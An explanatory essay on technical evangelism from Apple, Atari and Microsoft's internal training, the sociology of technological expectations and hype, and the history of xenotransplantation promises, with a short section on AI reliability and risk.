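# Corporate technical evangelism and public expectations of AI capability

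## What is a technical evangelist, and where did the job come from?

A technical evangelist is an employee with technical credibility who persuades people outside the company to adopt its technology and build on it. Most evangelists work in developer relations, the part of a technology company that teaches, supports and recruits outside programmers. They give talks, share sample code, answer questions and support the programmers they have already persuaded. The job began in the personal computer industry of the early 1980s, and companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) now employ evangelists too. Their work also affects people who never hear the talks, because programmers advise their employers, write books and articles, and build the products through which everyone else encounters a technology. Some of what buyers and officials believe about AI probably reaches them this way. But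 executives, salespeople, journalists and paid advisers spread much the same message, and no known study separates the evangelists' influence from theirs.

Evangelism is close to sales, and evangelists haven't agreed on where one ends and the other begins. Guy Kawasaki, who did the job at Apple, called it the purest form of sales, because the evangelist sells a dream and not an object. James Plamondon, who taught the job at Microsoft, told colleagues that they were "just salesmen" whose product happened to be technology. The practical difference is that a customer pays money, while a developer puts in months of work, usually unpaid by the company whose product it will help. Public relations staff mostly address the press and the general public, and lobbyists address the people who write laws and rules. An evangelist addresses people who can check at least some of the technical claims, which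 is why the company sends someone who can write code. These roles overlap, and Plamondon's own lessons covered magazine editors and Wall Street analysts as well as programmers.

### Apple, Atari and the name

Kawasaki (1990), in *The Macintosh Way*, credits the term "software evangelism" to Mike Murray of Apple's Macintosh division. According to Kawasaki (1993), in *Macintosh Insiders Ten Years Later*, Murray was the division's director of marketing and Mike Boich was its original software evangelist. Kawasaki joined Apple in 1983, and over the next year or so he and Boich pitched the Macintosh to hundreds of software companies. For much of that time, the computer was not yet on sale. When it went on sale in January 1984, it had a drawing program, a word processor, a spreadsheet and very little other software.

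Kawasaki describes a typical meeting. The software company's managers ask for $250,000 for development, a promise that Apple will bundle or advertise their program, and direct access to Apple's engineers. The evangelists put off answering until they have given a half-hour demonstration of early Macintosh programs, and then refuse every request. They add that the documentation is unfinished but available as photocopies for $150, that the developer will have to buy another Apple computer for $7,000 to write the program on, and that the program must fit into 128 kilobytes of memory. The managers respond by asking when they can get started.

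This is a comic scene from a book celebrating its author's trade, so it is better evidence of how evangelists saw themselves than of how software companies made decisions. Other episodes in the book are less flattering. Kawasaki spent almost two years failing to persuade anyone, including the database company Ashton-Tate, to write a powerful database for the Macintosh, and Apple eventually acquired one from two French developers. The evangelists also courted the wrong firms. They expected Lotus, which made the leading spreadsheet, to save the Macintosh, but the program that changed its fortunes was PageMaker, from a small company named Aldus. Aldus's president visited Apple in 1984 to show a kind of software that, Kawasaki says, nobody there had heard of the day before. Cult of Mac's *Apple survived 80s thanks to one piece of software, says Guy Kawasaki* reports that he later told an advertising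 audience that desktop publishing had saved Apple. Before that rescue, unsold Macintoshes were piling up at the beginning of 1985, and Mac History records Apple's first quarterly loss and the dismissal of a fifth of its staff.

The game designer Chris Crawford makes a rival claim in *I was the first software evangelist* (2014), on the site Erasmatazz. Crawford worked at Atari, which in 1980 still kept the technical details of its computers secret. Atari planned to sell the computers at a loss and earn the money back on its own software. Salespeople hated this, because retailers kept pointing out that Apple's competing machine had far more programs. In the autumn of 1980 Atari's chief executive released the technical information, and Crawford's manager proposed a group to support outside programmers. Crawford found that documents alone weren't enough, and from 1981 ran free two-day seminars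 around the country. They were closer to stage shows than lectures. Crawford would swing a joystick by its cord, smash it into a table, then plug it in and show that it still worked. A magazine writer who attended compared the atmosphere to a revival meeting and Crawford to a born-again evangelist, and the term remained in use.

The Apple and Atari accounts don't really conflict. Crawford claims to have done the work first but says somebody else supplied the term. *Let Chris Crawford teach you to program Atari's 8-bit computers* (Nutt, 2016) confirms part of his story by describing instructional videos he made at Atari for outside enthusiasts. But Crawford can't name the magazine that used the term, and only guesses that it spread from there to Apple. It seems safest to say that Atari had the activity by 1981 and that Apple made it a named job.

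### Why a company must persuade developers early

Both companies faced the same economic problem. A platform is a product, such as an operating system, on which other firms build their own products. Buyers value a platform largely for the products that run on it, and developers want to write for a platform with many buyers, so each group waits for the other.

Suppose a program costs $200,000 to write and earns its developer $50 a copy, and one computer owner in twenty buys it. The developer breaks even after 4,000 copies, which requires 80,000 computers in use. Before the computer goes on sale, none are in use, so the decision to write the program rests entirely on a forecast. That forecast depends on what other developers will do, because customers will buy the computer for their programs. If most developers expect the computer to succeed, they write for it and it has a decent chance, but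 if most expect it to fail, each of them is right to stay away. The company selling the computer therefore gains a great deal from changing what developers expect, even when it has nothing new to say about the machine.

Evangelism is also cheaper for a company than funding the development itself. In 1986 Kawasaki argued for a promotion by assuming that Apple's 10,000 developers each spent $100,000, for a total of $1 billion in research and development, about eight times what Apple itself was spending. He didn't get the promotion. The $100,000 was a guess, but the reasoning holds up even if it was several times too high.

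Outside developers are awkward allies, however, because they may also be competitors. Apple's own drawing and word-processing programs both inspired developers and took sales from them. Plamondon ran into the same conflict inside Microsoft after he got several makers of charting software to agree on a common standard. The plan needed the cooperation of the team behind Microsoft's spreadsheet, Excel. The manager in charge of Excel's charts saw no reason to improve competing products and refused, so the arrangement collapsed. Plamondon told colleagues that evangelism was always much harder inside the company than outside it.

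### What Microsoft taught its evangelists

Steve Ballmer introduced the role at Microsoft in 1987 to win developers for Windows. Most of what outsiders know about how the company then trained its evangelists comes from *Comes v. Microsoft*, a class action in Iowa. The plaintiffs alleged that Microsoft had used an illegal monopoly to overcharge consumers, and they sought $330 million. According to Groklaw's *Comes v. Microsoft Homepage*, an archive of the case, the trial opened on 1 December 2006 and ended in a settlement on 9 February 2007, so no jury evaluated the documents. Two exhibits concern evangelism directly. Exhibit 2456 is the transcript of a talk that Plamondon and a colleague, Marshall Goldberg, gave to Microsoft's developer relations group on 16 January 1996. Exhibit 3096 collects slides and memos, including a presentation titled "Evangelism is War".

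The trade paper Computerwoche reported the passage that caused the most trouble in court. In it, Plamondon described independent software companies as pawns that a platform vendor cannot win without and has to look after. In his words, "You can't let them feel like they're pawns in the struggle." The slides were about as blunt. In a copy posted under the title *How to get your platform accepted as a standard Microsoft style*, the statement that evangelists are just there to help developers is followed by a denial and then by "We're Here to Help MICROSOFT".

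The methods are more useful for understanding how expectations form than the insults that got the headlines. Techrights, a site very hostile to Microsoft, reproduces the 1996 transcript with commentary in *66 Pages of Microsoft Evilness*. The transcript includes a warning that poor sound may have caused errors, but the main lessons recur often enough that a few misheard words make little difference.

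Plamondon argued in the talk that developers write code according to what they think, and think according to what they read and hear: "To control mental output, you have to control mental input." Microsoft ran some of the channels that reached developers, including a programmers' magazine and a conference where nobody spoke without prior approval. For independent magazines, Plamondon advised joining the committee that chose authors and topics, and being so helpful that the editors came to depend on it. For independent conferences, he advised finding whoever set the agenda and giving that person plenty of free software and small favours.

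Plamondon also said that Microsoft employees should avoid giving conference talks if possible, because the audience wouldn't believe them. A consultant would be more credible and would welcome the exposure. In exchange, Microsoft could offer early copies of its software, a speaking slot, and a published article that established the author as an expert. Plamondon valued consultants for their "patina of objectivity", and because those who had spent months writing a book about a Microsoft technology had a personal interest in its success. If the technology failed, that work would be wasted. Such a consultant may be sincere, which makes this kind of influence hard for an audience to spot.

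In a post reproduced in *Microsoft's Secret Sauce for 'Success'*, Mark E. Smith quotes advice from Exhibit 3096 that the key to stacking a panel is "being able to choose the moderator", along with guidance on finding a pliable one. Smith also reports a recommendation that experts Microsoft had cultivated early should publish nothing in its favour, so that they would look independent when the company needed them. His report is second-hand, but it fits a passage from the same set of documents that *Harper's* magazine printed in April 2007 and Lighter (2007) copied to a mailing list for linguists in *The new "evangelism"*. The passage puts the word "independent" in quotation marks each time it recommends arranging praise from analysts, consultants and academics, and it suggests research money for the academics.

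Evangelists paid particular attention to analysts, who advise investors or corporate buyers on technology companies and their products. In 1996 Plamondon singled out those at banks such as Goldman Sachs, whose reports reached vice-presidents and the people above them. A 1997 memo quoted in Gruber (2007) compares analysts to nuclear weapons, as an important part of the arsenal that must be kept away from the enemy. It recommends hiring them to produce studies, with the word "Bribe" struck out before "Hire" as a joke. The studies were to "prove" that the technology was better than its rival and was gaining momentum faster. The claim about momentum bears on what developers expect others to do, so a programmer who doubts that Windows is better may still write for it after reading that everyone else is about to.

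It is hard to say how much of this worked. Plamondon was speaking to colleagues and enjoying it, and some of the successes seem smaller on inspection. Plamondon took credit for killing two conferences for Macintosh developers, but also said that the organiser of one was already losing money on it every year. A session on Windows programming was accepted at Macworld Expo, the main Macintosh trade show, after Plamondon sent free software and some medical articles about strokes to the organiser, whose husband had suffered strokes. But the session was left off the summary schedule and drew a poor crowd. The group also did not measure what developers believed. The sample objective in the talk was to have ten applications from a list of fifty meet Microsoft's requirements for Windows 95 by a given trade show.

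The teaching did spread through the company. Techrights' *How Microsoft May Deal with European Antitrust* (2009) quotes Plamondon as saying that in the late 1990s every newly hired evangelist had to attend these seminars. It wasn't much of a secret, either. More than three years before the trial, Willison's *Evangelism is WAR* (2003) linked to a chapter that Plamondon had put online under the same name, and Willison recommended it as a great read.

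Plamondon apologised by e-mail in January 2007, within about a week of the testimony. Computerwoche's *Microsoft employee apologizes to developers* quotes the e-mail, in which Plamondon called the pawns metaphor "offensive and inaccurate" and promised not to use it again, but did not withdraw any of the methods. Techrights (2008) quotes a later, broader statement in which Plamondon wrote that many of the practices "were wrong", that anyone who still followed them was wrong too, and that Microsoft had welcomed the practices and endorsed them as official policy.

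Frederic Lucas-Conwell, a consultant who had surveyed technology evangelists, told Computerwoche that if Microsoft really treated developers that way, it was outside the industry norm, and that "technical evangelism is not about manipulation." His opinion can't settle much, because it was one person's conditional judgment and he had just presented his survey at a conference of evangelists. Kawasaki's book allows a rough comparison with Apple, which also gave developers prerelease software and steep discounts and hoped they would spread the word. Kawasaki doesn't recommend hiding the connection, however. Gifts and early access were therefore probably ordinary practice, while the disguised speakers and stacked panels are documented for one company, Microsoft, in one decade.

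### Capability, reliability and risk

The demonstrations that Boich and Kawasaki gave in 1983 were decent evidence of what the software would do for a customer, because a program that could draw a circle on the evangelist's Macintosh could draw the same circle on the customer's. A demonstration of an AI product is weaker evidence that the product will work the same way for the customer.

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It may answer the same question well one day and badly the next, or fail when the wording changes slightly. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, to take a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

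An online shop might use a language model to answer e-mails about refunds. Capability is what the model can do at its best, which might include untangling a complaint about three orders and two currencies that would take an employee twenty minutes. Reliability is how often it correctly answers the e-mails customers actually send, with their typing errors and missing order numbers. If it is right 98 per cent of the time and the shop receives 500 e-mails a day, ten customers a day get a wrong answer. If the shop instead uses an agent that handles each refund in five steps, and each step goes right 98 per cent of the time, all five steps succeed in only about 90 per cent of cases (0.98 to the fifth power), assuming the errors are independent and nobody catches them. Failures then rise from ten a day to nearly fifty.

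Risk depends on how likely harm is and how bad it would be, so the same error rate can mean very different risks. A wrong answer that an employee reads before it goes out takes a minute to correct, while an agent that can move money may pay the wrong person, or pay a thief who has worked out what to write to it. Better models don't necessarily lower the risk, because a shop impressed by a demonstration may let the agent approve larger refunds and stop checking them.

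## How can a promise about a technology change what people do now?

An expectation is a publicly shared statement about what a technology will do, which people take into account when they act. A shop owner who stops checking refunds after a good demonstration is acting on one. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study such statements and mostly leave forecasting to others. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as looking at the future instead of looking into it. For example, a sociologist of expectations asks who is saying today that hydrogen cars will be common in twenty years, who believes it, and who has already spent money because of it.

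The founding studies are about scientists, companies, research funders and patients, so applying them to evangelists is an inference. It is a small one, because most of an evangelist's job is getting people to act on an expectation.

### From promise to requirement

The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that people convert promises into requirements. It starts when somebody says in public that a technology has a great future. Anyone who might use, fund or compete with it now has to take a position. Ignoring the claim is a position too, because a manager who ignores it may later have to explain why a rival got there first. If enough people take the claim seriously, they stop discussing whether to pursue the technology and start discussing how, which produces an agenda of problems to solve. A company or ministry then funds the agenda, and whoever accepts the money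 is obliged to produce results, although the work was optional when the promise was first made.

One of van Lente's cases is membrane technology, which he revisited with Arie Rip in a 1998 article. A membrane is a thin sheet that lets only some substances through. Hospitals use membranes to clean the blood of kidney patients, and desalination plants use them to remove salt from seawater. The people doing this work had little reason to see themselves as colleagues. Then researchers and officials began to talk about "membrane technology" as a single field with a promising future. According to van Lente and Rip, this talk came first and the field formed around it.

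Advocates could say that membranes would separate chemicals with much less energy than distillation, which works by boiling. A chemical company that heard this had to decide whether to hire somebody who understood membranes, and a ministry looking for promising technologies had to decide whether this was one. The promise was too general to serve as a research plan, so the people who took it up had to turn it into narrower problems, such as how to keep the membranes from clogging. In the 1980s the Dutch government set up a membrane research programme, and a university group that took its money then had to work on such problems and report back. Van Lente describes the outcome as a social world that emerged around the promise of a possible future technology. None of this required anyone to lie or even to be wrong, and membranes did turn out to be useful.

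The thesis's smaller case is a research project at the chemical company AKZO, where expectations shaped what the project worked on and also protected it. A sponsor who has paid for a future result will put up with some disappointing years, which helps a project that is slow but sound, and also one that is slow because it doesn't work. The larger case is the worldwide race for high-definition television, which van Lente uses to show how the promise of technology in general works in Western culture. Brown and Michael summarise the point by comparing "progress" with justice or freedom, as something everybody supports and nobody has to define. If an evangelist can present a product as the next step of progress, a sceptical listener has to argue against progress as well as the product.

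Three cases show that promises can turn into requirements, but not how often they do. Van Lente chose promises that people had acted on, whereas people presumably hear most promises and do nothing.

### When believing a promise helps to make it true

Scholars call a statement performative when it helps to bring about what it describes. The standard example is a rumour that a bank is about to fail. Depositors who believe it withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Moore's law is an example with a better outcome. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Chip makers and their suppliers came to plan around the prediction because they expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it. Their planning helped to keep it roughly true for decades.

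Belief alone isn't enough, however. Brown and Michael insist on separating how people represent the future from what then happens, and remark that "the past is littered with failed futures". Brown (2003) adds in *Hope Against Hype* that the materials must eventually behave as promised. Pollock and Williams think early work in this tradition too readily assumed that promises succeed, and paid too little attention to those that failed or only half succeeded.

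How far belief can make a promise true depends on what is promised. The claims about momentum that Microsoft's evangelists wanted from analysts could become true if enough developers believed them. If the promise is that AI will be able to do some task in five years, belief can attract money for chips and researchers, which improves the odds, but the research may still fail. If a company says that a product on sale today answers 99 per cent of refund e-mails correctly, belief can't make the claim true. The figure is already right or wrong when the customer signs, and a customer who believes a wrong one may be worse off for having stopped checking. A sponsor might reasonably be patient with a five-year research promise, but the same patience isn't appropriate for a claim about a current product.

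These kinds of promise are easy to confuse in practice, because the same speaker often makes all of them in one talk.

### Why promises grow, and why support can vanish

People who propose a new technology need money and allies before they have much to show, and they compete with others for the same money. Brown concludes that they will "almost necessarily" exaggerate their promises, since modest ones wouldn't attract enough interest. Brown and Michael describe a related pressure on companies in crowded markets, where each company tries to compete for the next market and, as its rivals do the same, all their claims reach further into the future.

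Exaggeration doesn't require dishonesty. Suppose ten teams estimate how long it will take to develop a new battery. The true answer is ten years, and their honest guesses range from six to fifteen. A funder who backs the fastest plan picks the team that most underestimated the time, and the public hears six years. If the teams notice how the funder chose, they will probably all take a few years off their next estimates, which will then be less sincere.

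A promise about a technology is hard to revise once funding has arrived. Innovators, investors, regulators and future users have all made commitments to one another based on it, forming what Brown calls a community of promise. Lowering expectations a little would be sensible, but whoever does so first risks appearing to have lost faith.

Brown reports van Lente's explanation of why support for a technology can collapse suddenly. As problems become more apparent, the technology's backers get nervous, so its advocates have to make stronger public claims even as private doubts grow. Eventually, keeping up expectations takes too much effort and support collapses, usually followed by a search for somebody to blame. Brown thinks British research on transplanting animal organs into people ended this way, when its main corporate backer withdrew almost overnight.

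Support for a technology can end abruptly when each backer's decision to stay depends on how many others stay. For example, ten companies might jointly back one, each willing to stay only while at least seven others do. If two leave, each of the remaining eight still has seven partners, which is just enough, and the coalition looks fairly stable. If a third leaves, the remaining seven have only six partners each, and all of them go. Real backers don't have such neat thresholds, but they do watch each other, and advocates' louder claims make it harder for them to tell how worried the others are.

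People who have been disappointed also treat the next promise differently. In *Competing expectations*, a thesis on the hydrogen car, Bakker (2011) found that expectations for the car were low at the time, largely because the hydrogen community had promised too much. Bakker distinguishes enactors, who champion an option, from selectors, who choose between options. Evangelists would belong among the enactors. When general expectations are low, selectors tend to support fewer options, both because they have less money and because they worry that backing many would signal that none is convincing. A technology that might have survived on its merits can therefore lose its funding, partly because funding it would seem to cast doubt on the others.

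### Who has the fewest doubts?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that it is an oversimplification to say that the people who know a technology best trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it, and proposes a more complicated pattern. The idea goes back to *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems that draws on 140 interviews with engineers, military officers and officials, including the former defence secretaries Robert McNamara and James Schlesinger.

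Missile accuracy suited the question because nobody could check it directly. American crews tested their long-range missiles over the ocean, but in a nuclear war they would have fired them over the Arctic at the Soviet Union. People had to infer wartime accuracy from these tests, and they disagreed about how safe that inference was.

MacKenzie arranges people by their distance from the production of knowledge about the technology:

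- Those directly involved in producing the knowledge, such as guidance engineers, have considerable doubts. They know how many assumptions went into the published figure.
- Those committed to the technology or to the institution behind it, who use the knowledge without producing it, have the fewest doubts. They receive the figure without most of the assumptions.
- Those who are alienated from the institution, or committed to a rival technology, have considerable doubts again. In the missile case, this included people who preferred bomber aircraft.

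The certainty trough is the dip in the middle of a graph of uncertainty against distance. Uncertainty starts high, falls, then rises again as distance increases.

Collins (1997), in *Expertise*, uses studies of scientific controversies to support the first half of the curve. Scientists very close to the research front know the many points at which an experiment or an argument could be wrong, and people further away are more certain because they can't see the complexity. MacKenzie adds that certainty doesn't keep rising with distance, because some distant people have reasons to distrust whoever supplies the knowledge.

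This leads to fairly specific predictions about AI. Engineers who test a model should be more doubtful about its reliability than the managers who have bought it. An official in charge of a programme to adopt AI should be more confident than both the engineers and officials with no stake in it. Outsiders who distrust AI companies should doubt most of the companies' figures, including the correct ones. Someone who has never thought about AI isn't on the curve, and a buyer who is still comparing products isn't in the trough yet, because commitment is what puts people there.

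An evangelist's position is harder to determine. Someone who writes code every day and knows where the product fails is close to the engineers. Someone who gives the company's demonstrations but never sees its test results is a committed user of other people's knowledge, and would be expected to have very few doubts and to be sincere about it. The audience can't easily tell them apart, since both can write code on stage. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

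The curve is only a rough guide. MacKenzie offered it as a schematic summary of several pieces of research, without units on either axis. The engineers who build a technology may also be as committed to it as any buyer, because their salaries and reputations depend on it. And the curve describes how much people doubt a technology, not whether their doubts are justified. An engineer who has spent years looking at failures may underestimate a system that works well enough for its users.

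Brown gives one piece of supporting evidence from outside the military. A member of the British body that oversaw animal-to-human transplants recalled that success had seemed "just around the corner", and Brown connects this to policy people's distance from the basic research. One person's memory of a mistake is weak evidence by itself, but it is what we would expect from MacKenzie's scheme.

### Gartner's hype cycle

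Technology buyers have their own theory of how expectations rise and fall, the hype cycle, which is far better known than the sociologists' work. Jackie Fenn introduced it in 1995 at Gartner, an analyst firm that advises corporate buyers. It is a curve of expectations over time. Some event sets off interest in a technology, and expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". They fall into a "trough of disillusionment" when early users are disappointed, recover along a "slope of enlightenment" as people learn what the technology is good for, and level off at a "plateau of productivity". (Gartner's trough, a period of low expectations, is unrelated to MacKenzie's, which is a position where people have few doubts.) Every year Gartner publishes new charts that place current technologies along the curve.

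*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a chapter of Pollock and Williams's book *After Hype* (2026), draws on interviews with Fenn, who recalled the original chart as "an adopter beware type of message". But even then, Fenn thought the serious threats to a company's survival probably came from moving too late. Over time Gartner made the chart into a tool for timing purchases. Gartner encourages clients to classify themselves as aggressive, moderate or conservative. An aggressive company might buy near the peak, while another might deliberately buy in the trough of disillusionment, ahead of competitors who have lost interest.

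Rip, van Lente's co-author on membranes, described the hype cycle in 2006 as a folk theory, and *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) repeats the criticism that the cycle has no empirical basis. A folk theory is a generalisation that practitioners draw from experience and find useful but haven't properly tested. It may still be right. Most people who have worked in technology for long can name something that followed the curve, but they may have forgotten the technologies that rose steadily and those that crashed and never recovered.

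A proper test would start from a list of technologies fixed in advance, measure expectations for each the same way every year, and count how many went through the stages in order. The curve is awkward to test this way because a technology that has been out of favour for fifteen years could be a counterexample or could still be in the trough. Gartner's yearly charts are easier to check, since they include estimates of how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau, and Gartner can mark one as likely to become obsolete before then.

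Even a good match would need careful interpretation, because the chart may be performative. If Gartner places a technology at the peak and thousands of clients decide to wait, those clients have helped to cause the disappointment that follows. Pollock and Williams believe the chart does shape markets this way. But the promised recovery, the most reassuring part of the curve, is also the part that most needs evidence, because if selectors respond to low expectations by dropping options, as Bakker found, a technology in the trough may lose the support it needs to climb out.

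### What counts as hype?

Everyone in these debates agrees that hype involves high expectations and promotion, but they disagree about whether it must also involve exaggeration. The definition a researcher chooses affects what they look for.

Bareis defines hype as a social dynamic that people create by staging and circulating a claim about rising value, where the claim is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". Bareis calls the people who drive it hypers, and describes them using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who cares about the truth enough to hide it, and a bullshitter, who cares only about what a statement will achieve and not whether it is true. If hypers are bullshitters in this sense, correcting their facts is largely ineffective and may even give them more attention. Bareis recommends denying them a platform instead, or questioning their authority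 to speak on the subject.

The best argument for this view is that a neutral vocabulary can hide who gains and who loses from hype. Some people profit from a wave of hype even when it ends badly, and the losses often fall on people who did little to start it. Bareis's most telling example is ChatGPT's early landing page, which invited visitors to ask it anything. The chatbot could not look anything up at the time, and it produced false statements in fluent prose. A company that invites such questions while knowing about the false statements does seem to care more about the impression it makes than about the facts.

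The evidence is weaker on what the speakers had in mind. Bareis studied the websites of six chatbots, the public statements of 17 prominent technology figures and 86 articles from the *New York Times*, covering November 2022 to August 2024. Public texts can show that a claim was grand, but showing that the speaker didn't care whether it was true requires other evidence. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT warned that it sometimes gave plausible but incorrect answers, which a company entirely indifferent to the truth would be unlikely to publish. The 17 figures include chief executives with products to sell, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, scientists who helped to develop the underlying methods and have warned about where they might lead. Bareis also found that the picture of a battle between technology giants came more from the newspaper than from the executives, which spreads the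 responsibility more widely. Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that the word "race" sometimes caused him concern.

Private records would be a fairer test of Bareis's account of executives. The account would be doubtful if their confidential forecasts matched their public ones, if they corrected their errors, or if they lost their own money on their promises. Internal messages in which insiders mocked the public claims would support it. The word "implausible" is also a problem, because people have to judge plausibility at the time, and a promise that most experts found implausible may later come true.

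Pollock and Williams want researchers to study hype without assuming in advance that it is true or false. They take this principle of symmetry from the sociology of science, where it means explaining accepted and rejected theories by the same kinds of causes. Their strongest argument is that researchers who sort promises by how they turned out are using information that nobody had when buyers were deciding. A buyer who has to choose a product this year can't wait ten years to learn which promises came true. Scholars who call only the failed promises hype also won't learn why people believed the successful ones, which were often just as speculative at first.

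Pollock and Williams also object to treating all hype as the same. They distinguish "hype in the wild", the bold and largely unchecked claims of famous entrepreneurs, from "tamed hype", which has passed through analysts who question a company and compare it with others. They argue that buyers can increasingly use hype as information when making decisions, instead of trying to ignore it, though they don't think the tame kind has replaced the wild kind.

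The claim that analysts have tamed hype would be wrong if their judgments were no better than chance at picking the promises that companies keep. Pollock and Williams admit that analysts can't verify promises about the future, and that the extent of the shift in how buyers decide "remains to be demonstrated empirically". They also learned much of what they know from analysts and from the specialists whom companies hire to deal with analysts, and both groups earn their living by making hype look manageable. The principle of symmetry has a different weakness. Some claims are false when people make them, and the speaker could have checked. If such claims spread or collapse differently from honest guesses, a researcher who chooses not to separate the two will miss one of the main reasons that promises spread or collapse.

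The two sides of this dispute are partly talking about different promises. Symmetry suits forecasts, which nobody can check yet, while Bareis's suspicion better suits statements about products that already exist. It therefore seems best to use "hype" for a wave of high expectations spread by promotion, and to ask separately of each claim whether the speaker had good grounds for it, whether they believed it, and whether it came true.

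People can sincerely make a promise about a technology with little evidence, and acting on it can go badly even if the prediction comes true. Apple's evangelists seem to have believed what they told software companies about the Macintosh in 1983, though they had little evidence beyond a working demonstration. They were right that the computer would find buyers but mostly wrong about why. A developer who trusted them might have done well or gone out of business before PageMaker revived Macintosh sales.

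## What became of the promises made for genomics and nanotechnology?

### Pig organs

Xenotransplantation means transplanting animal organs, tissues or cells into people. In the 1990s its backers expected genetically modified pigs to end the shortage of human organs, and they predicted unusually specific dates and market sizes.

Imutran, a small company in Cambridge, England, bred the first pig carrying a human gene for use in animal-to-human transplants in December 1992. According to Frontline's *the business of xenotransplantation*, a web page accompanying an American television documentary, the company announced about eighteen months later that the pig's descendants might be ready for human trials by 1996.

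Imutran had evidence that genetically modified pig hearts could survive for weeks in monkeys. Human blood contains antibodies that attach to a sugar on pig cells and activate complement, a group of blood proteins that destroys foreign cells. This kills an ordinary pig organ within minutes or hours. Human cells carry proteins that restrain complement, but the pig versions give little protection against human complement. David White, one of Imutran's founders, therefore gave pigs the human gene for one of these proteins. *Contributions of Europeans to Xenotransplantation Research* (Iwanczyk, Vasudev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the modified hearts survived for up to 62 days in monkeys that also received drugs to suppress their immune systems. But the monkeys kept their own hearts, so the pig hearts weren't keeping them alive.

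Other kinds of rejection can take days or years to appear. *Clinical impact of high-profile animal-based research reported in the UK national press* (Bailey and Balls, 2020) quotes White as saying in 1995, in answer to this worry, that "the other hurdles have not raised their head" during the experiments. An experiment that ends after two months can't show much about rejection that takes years. But *The Times* reported in September 1995 that the first transplants should begin the following year.

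In early 1996 an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Brothers forecast a $6 billion market for modified pig organs by 2010. Frontline describes venture capitalists reading the report and newspaper columnists recommending the companies to small investors. The largest backers already sold products to transplant or kidney patients. The Swiss drug company Sandoz, which funded and then bought Imutran, made much of its profit from an anti-rejection drug that recipients of pig organs would also need. Sandoz became part of Novartis in 1996, and ISIS's *Sustainable Science Audit*, a paper by campaigners against the research, puts Novartis's later pledge to the field at $1 billion. Baxter, which sold dialysis equipment, took 70 per cent of Imutran's American rival Nextran, whose pig kidneys might one day have reduced the need for dialysis.

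Regulators acted on the forecast too. A British regulator told Brown and Michael that the committee overseeing the field included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, because everyone expected whole organs to be transplanted. Yet an American company, Diacrin, was already testing pig nerve cells in people with Parkinson's disease. Another member told Brown that people underplayed the harm to the monkeys and grossly overestimated the benefits. British regulators weigh the suffering in an animal experiment against its expected benefits, so an inflated forecast helped justify some of the most severe experiments the law permitted.

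In May 2000 somebody leaked Imutran's internal documents to Uncaged Campaigns, a British animal rights group. PBS reports that more than 420 monkeys and nearly 50 baboons died in the experiments, and that average survival was 13 days. The *Daily Express* ran the story on 21 and 22 September, according to *xeno news xeno death knell*, a page on the campaign site GMWatch that also accuses Imutran of misleading publicity. Imutran and Novartis obtained an injunction against publication of the documents. On 26 September, BioCentury's *BioTransplant and Novartis form xenotransplant company* (2000) reported that Novartis would move the research into a new American company, in which it would own 67 per cent. Imutran closed at the end of the year.

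The sudden withdrawal that Brown describes came just as reports emerged that Imutran had concealed negative findings. The leak probably didn't end the project, since large companies rarely negotiate a joint venture in four days, and Novartis kept two-thirds of this one. Birmingham (2000), in *New xeno joint venture*, says Novartis was unhappy with pig hearts lasting an average of 39 days in monkeys. White had reported an average of 40 days in 1995. If the two figures measure the same thing, five years of work hadn't improved the result. Iwanczyk and colleagues, one of whom worked at Imutran, instead blame animal rights activists and the legal risk of infecting a patient with a pig virus. The company denied that protests had driven it out. All of these may have contributed, but if the hearts had lasted for years, Novartis would probably have put up with the activists.

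Julia Greenstein, the head of the new company, admitted in PharmaVoice's *Animal Farm* (2002) that the field had made short-term "promises that haven't come to fruition". Pig organs were still not on sale in 2010.

Research continued even though Imutran, Nextran and the joint venture all went out of business. Before it closed, the joint venture was one of two companies that bred pigs without the troublesome sugar, and from 2014 researchers could use the gene-editing method CRISPR to make many changes at once. *Xenotransplantation* (Abdi, 2026), an interview with the pioneer David Cooper, dates the first transplant of a modified pig heart into a patient to 2022 and the first kidney to 2024. NYU Langone Health's *First gene edited pig kidney transplant clinical trial begins* announced the first operation in a formal trial in late 2025. The trial starts with six patients, and its sponsor hopes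 eventually to apply for approval to sell the kidneys. *A Genetically Modified Pig Kidney Kept a Man Alive* (Kuta, 2026) reports that a pig kidney kept one man off dialysis for a record 271 days and was the first to serve as a bridge to a human transplant. But Cooper says that two of the first four pig kidneys at Massachusetts General Hospital showed damage that current methods don't prevent.

White correctly predicted that modifying the pig would help, but expected trials to start almost thirty years earlier than they did. Investors who trusted the idea in 1996 still lost money, because the companies they backed didn't last long enough to benefit.

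### When is it fair to call a promise broken?

Bailey and Balls followed up 27 breakthroughs from animal research that British national newspapers reported in 1995. They counted one clear success, 20 failures and six in between, although their detailed table lists 21 failures. Bailey works for Cruelty Free International, which campaigns against animal experiments. They scored strictly, counting a treatment without approval as a failure and giving only partial credit to one approved for a narrower use than the newspaper had suggested.

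A verdict of "failed" can mean that a particular product failed, that it missed its date, or that the whole idea was mistaken, and even twenty-five years of evidence, the span the paper used, often supports only the first two. When it appeared in October 2020, the paper listed ras inhibitors (drugs against a protein that drives many cancers), DNA vaccines and pig organs among the failures. Within fifteen months, American regulators had approved a drug against one form of the ras protein, India had authorised a DNA vaccine against Covid-19, and surgeons in Maryland had given a patient a pig heart. The newspapers were still wrong about the timing, and the ras drug works differently from those in the 1995 story.

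Brown reports that the British government's 2003 white paper on genetics, *Our Inheritance, Our Future*, promised £10 million over three years to revive gene therapy, which treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells. It also suggested that regulators might license treatments within five to ten years. Critics thought this far too optimistic, with some reason, because a French trial had recently stopped after two patients developed leukaemia.

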